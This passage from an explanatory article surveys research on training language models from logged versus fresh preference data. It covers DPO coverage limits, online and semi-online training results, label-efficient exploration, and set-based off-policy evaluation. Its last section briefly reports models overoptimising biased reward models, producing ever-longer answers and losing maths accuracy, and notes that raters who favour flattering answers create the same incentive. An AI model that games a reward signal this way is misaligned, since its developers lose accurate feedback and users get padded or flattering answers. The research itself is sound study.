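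Song and colleagues proved that DPO therefore needs a log that covers every answer a candidate model might give, while reinforcement learning with a reward model needs coverage only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. If predicted rewards stay between −R and R, that divergence is at most 2R/β. This limit is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence could reach 20, which leaves room for answers to become hundreds of millions of times as likely as before. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited divergence can still allow very large changes in likelihood.

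They also tested a partial remedy that uses new answers but needs no new labels. The language model generates the answers during training, and the developer uses them only to calculate the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 percent with ordinary DPO to 50.5 percent, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

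Researchers have often observed that DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers, which moves probability to unseen answers. Song and colleagues point out that this is desirable if the log contains only mediocre answers and the network correctly infers from them what a better one looks like. But the log doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell whether that inference is correct.

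### Stored answers against new ones

In 2024, it was unclear whether new answers would help much in practice, since a reward model trained on stored comparisons adds no human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues tested this on four public datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained a large preference model on the original human comparisons and used it in place of raters to relabel the data and judge the final results. Offline training used the relabelled comparisons directly. In online training, the language model wrote new answers, and a smaller preference model trained on the same comparisons chose between them.

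Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same distance from the starting model. Both methods eventually overoptimised. The smaller preference model became less accurate as the language model's answers moved away from the stored ones.

Tang and colleagues tested whether data coverage explained the gap between offline and online training. They saved every pair of answers from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. With the same data, the offline method hardly improved on three of the four datasets, but it nearly caught up on the fourth, which consisted of conversations from Chat Arena. Training on answers from the best online models didn't solve the problem either, but data from a model close to the one being trained did help.

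The timing of an answer in training therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it appears at all. A comparison of two answers that a model currently gives can correct its mistakes, while a comparison from a much later stage may involve answers it would almost never write. The coverage theory concerns what a method can guarantee, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but the result means that adding varied answers to a log may not be enough.

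Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, asked how new the answers have to be. The team, mostly at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and, separately, on requests from real ChatGPT users. In semi-online training, a copy of the model wrote the answers, and the researchers updated this copy only after a set number of training steps. For mathematics, a program checked each answer against the known solution. For the other requests, an existing reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. The table also includes GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that learns from a whole group of answers:

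| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

GPT-4o judged the two tests on the right. On AlpacaEval, updating the copy occasionally gave most of the benefit of updating it at every step. In mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as constant updating, with a score of 58.9. A developer could therefore collect judgements in batches, which would be much easier with human raters than asking for them after every step.

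### Fresh labels at Google DeepMind

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured how many fewer labels a developer needs when collecting them during training. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. A simulated rater, which they built from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made all the choices.

The training that the researchers call offline would count as online in the studies by Tang and Song. The starting model wrote all the answers for comparison, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the simulated rater's choices. Those labels were the only old data, because the language model then learned from new answers that the reward model scored.

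In their online method, the language model writes 16 answers to each request and the simulated rater compares two of them. After every 64 requests, the researchers update both the reward model and the language model. They add 100 small networks to the reward model and choose the pair of answers whose predicted result varies most across these networks. Comparing an answer that describes a comment as positive with one that describes it as neutral would teach the system more than comparing two that both describe it as positive. They also add a small positive number to every training signal, because online training eventually collapsed without it.

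This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000, at least with a simulated rater. Several changes together produced this improvement. Online training without the special choice of pairs also beat offline training, but by less.

The thousandfold gain in the paper's abstract is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results,

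win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. The curves suggest that the online method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. To reach that figure, the offline curve has to continue to 5,000 times as many labels as in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison with the starting model. If the online method levelled off earlier, the gain could be much smaller.

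None of the recent comparisons used people to judge new answers:

| Study | What chose between new answers | What judged the final models |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | a small preference model | a large preference model |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | a reward model or a mathematics checker | GPT-4 models or known solutions |
| Asghari and colleagues | a simulated rater | the same simulated rater |

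Using simulated raters made large experiments affordable and consistent, but it probably also made learning easier. The simulated rater at Google DeepMind followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward models assume that same model. Human raters get tired, disagree with one another and may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Other researchers study how to choose the most useful comparisons. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for pairs of answers that differ in ways past comparisons rarely covered. This bonus works like the exploration bonus in the hiring study.

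### Estimating a new model's results from old rankings

A developer may want to use the log only to check whether a new model is better, without training on it. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) adapts the estimators for logged bandit feedback to rankings. In this setting, the old model produces an ordered list of K of the L possible answers, and a person reorders the list by preference. A model succeeds if its first answer is also the person's favourite.

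The direct method fits a reward model to the rankings and uses it to predict the new model's success rate. Inverse propensity weighting works as before, treating each list as a single action. A doubly robust estimate again combines the two methods.

Bhargava and colleagues improved on these methods by assuming that a person's favourite depends on which answers are listed, not on their order. Suppose the old model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The old model listed A, then B, and the person preferred B. Ordinary weighting counts this record as zero because the first answer wasn't the favourite. But under this assumption, the record also shows that the model would have succeeded if it had listed B first.

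The improved method, SetIPS, uses this information. The old model produces the set {A, B}, in either order, with probability 0.514 and the new one with probability 0.45, so the weight is 0.875. Given that set, the new model would list B first with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The record therefore contributes 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.66. A set is more likely than any one ordering of it, which keeps the weights smaller. If people rank all L answers, every weight is one.

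SetIPS is unbiased if the developer knows both models' probabilities and the old model could have produced every set that the new one might. For a language model, the calculation has to cover a limited list of possible answers. The assumption that order doesn't matter would fail if people tended to favour whichever answer they saw first.

In simulations with seven possible answers and a correct type of reward model, a doubly robust version of SetIPS was the most accurate. When the researchers added errors to the reward model, the direct method became the least accurate, while the doubly robust methods did better. The researchers also tested the methods on 500 requests from the public Nectar dataset, each with seven answers from various language models. They treated Microsoft's Phi-3 as the old model and gradually shifted the new one towards Llama 3. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists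 of more than two answers. With two, the direct method did well because people were about equally likely to prefer either answer.

This test does not closely match real use. Phi-3 did not write the answers, and the rankings may not be human, since Nectar comes from a project on learning from AI feedback. The measure of success also compares a model's first answer only with other answers the same model would give, so a model that writes bad answers can score well by putting the least bad one first.

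### What more labels can't correct

New labels fill gaps in the log. If a reward model overrates a new kind of answer, raters will soon see examples and reject them. But if the raters also overrate it, their labels will confirm the error.

Lanchantin and colleagues had a version of this problem. Their reward model was biased towards long answers, and the answers grew longer during online and semi-online training. To compensate, they adjusted for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Training only on that reward model's choices also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, even though the model did much better on general requests. Constantly updating the answers didn't prevent either effect, because the same reward model scored all of them. This evidence comes from an automated judge, but human raters who like long or flattering answers would create the same incentive.

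The choice of raters also affects how the model answers. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer blunt answers to medical questions and 30 percent prefer gentle ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for blunt answers is higher by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the starting model writes each kind half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives a blunt answer 99.98 percent of the time. If 60 percent of the raters had instead preferred gentle answers, the best policy would give a gentle answer 98 percent of the time. A million more labels from the same group would make the estimate of its average preference more precise but leave the result almost unchanged.

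Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty may not reveal such a division among raters. Once the 100 networks at Google DeepMind all predict that a blunt answer has a 70 percent chance of winning, their predictions no longer differ, so the system selects other pairs to compare even though the raters remain divided.

A developer could respond by recruiting more varied raters or by fitting separate rewards for different groups. Separate rewards require a record of who made each choice, which is missing from a log that contains only the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one.
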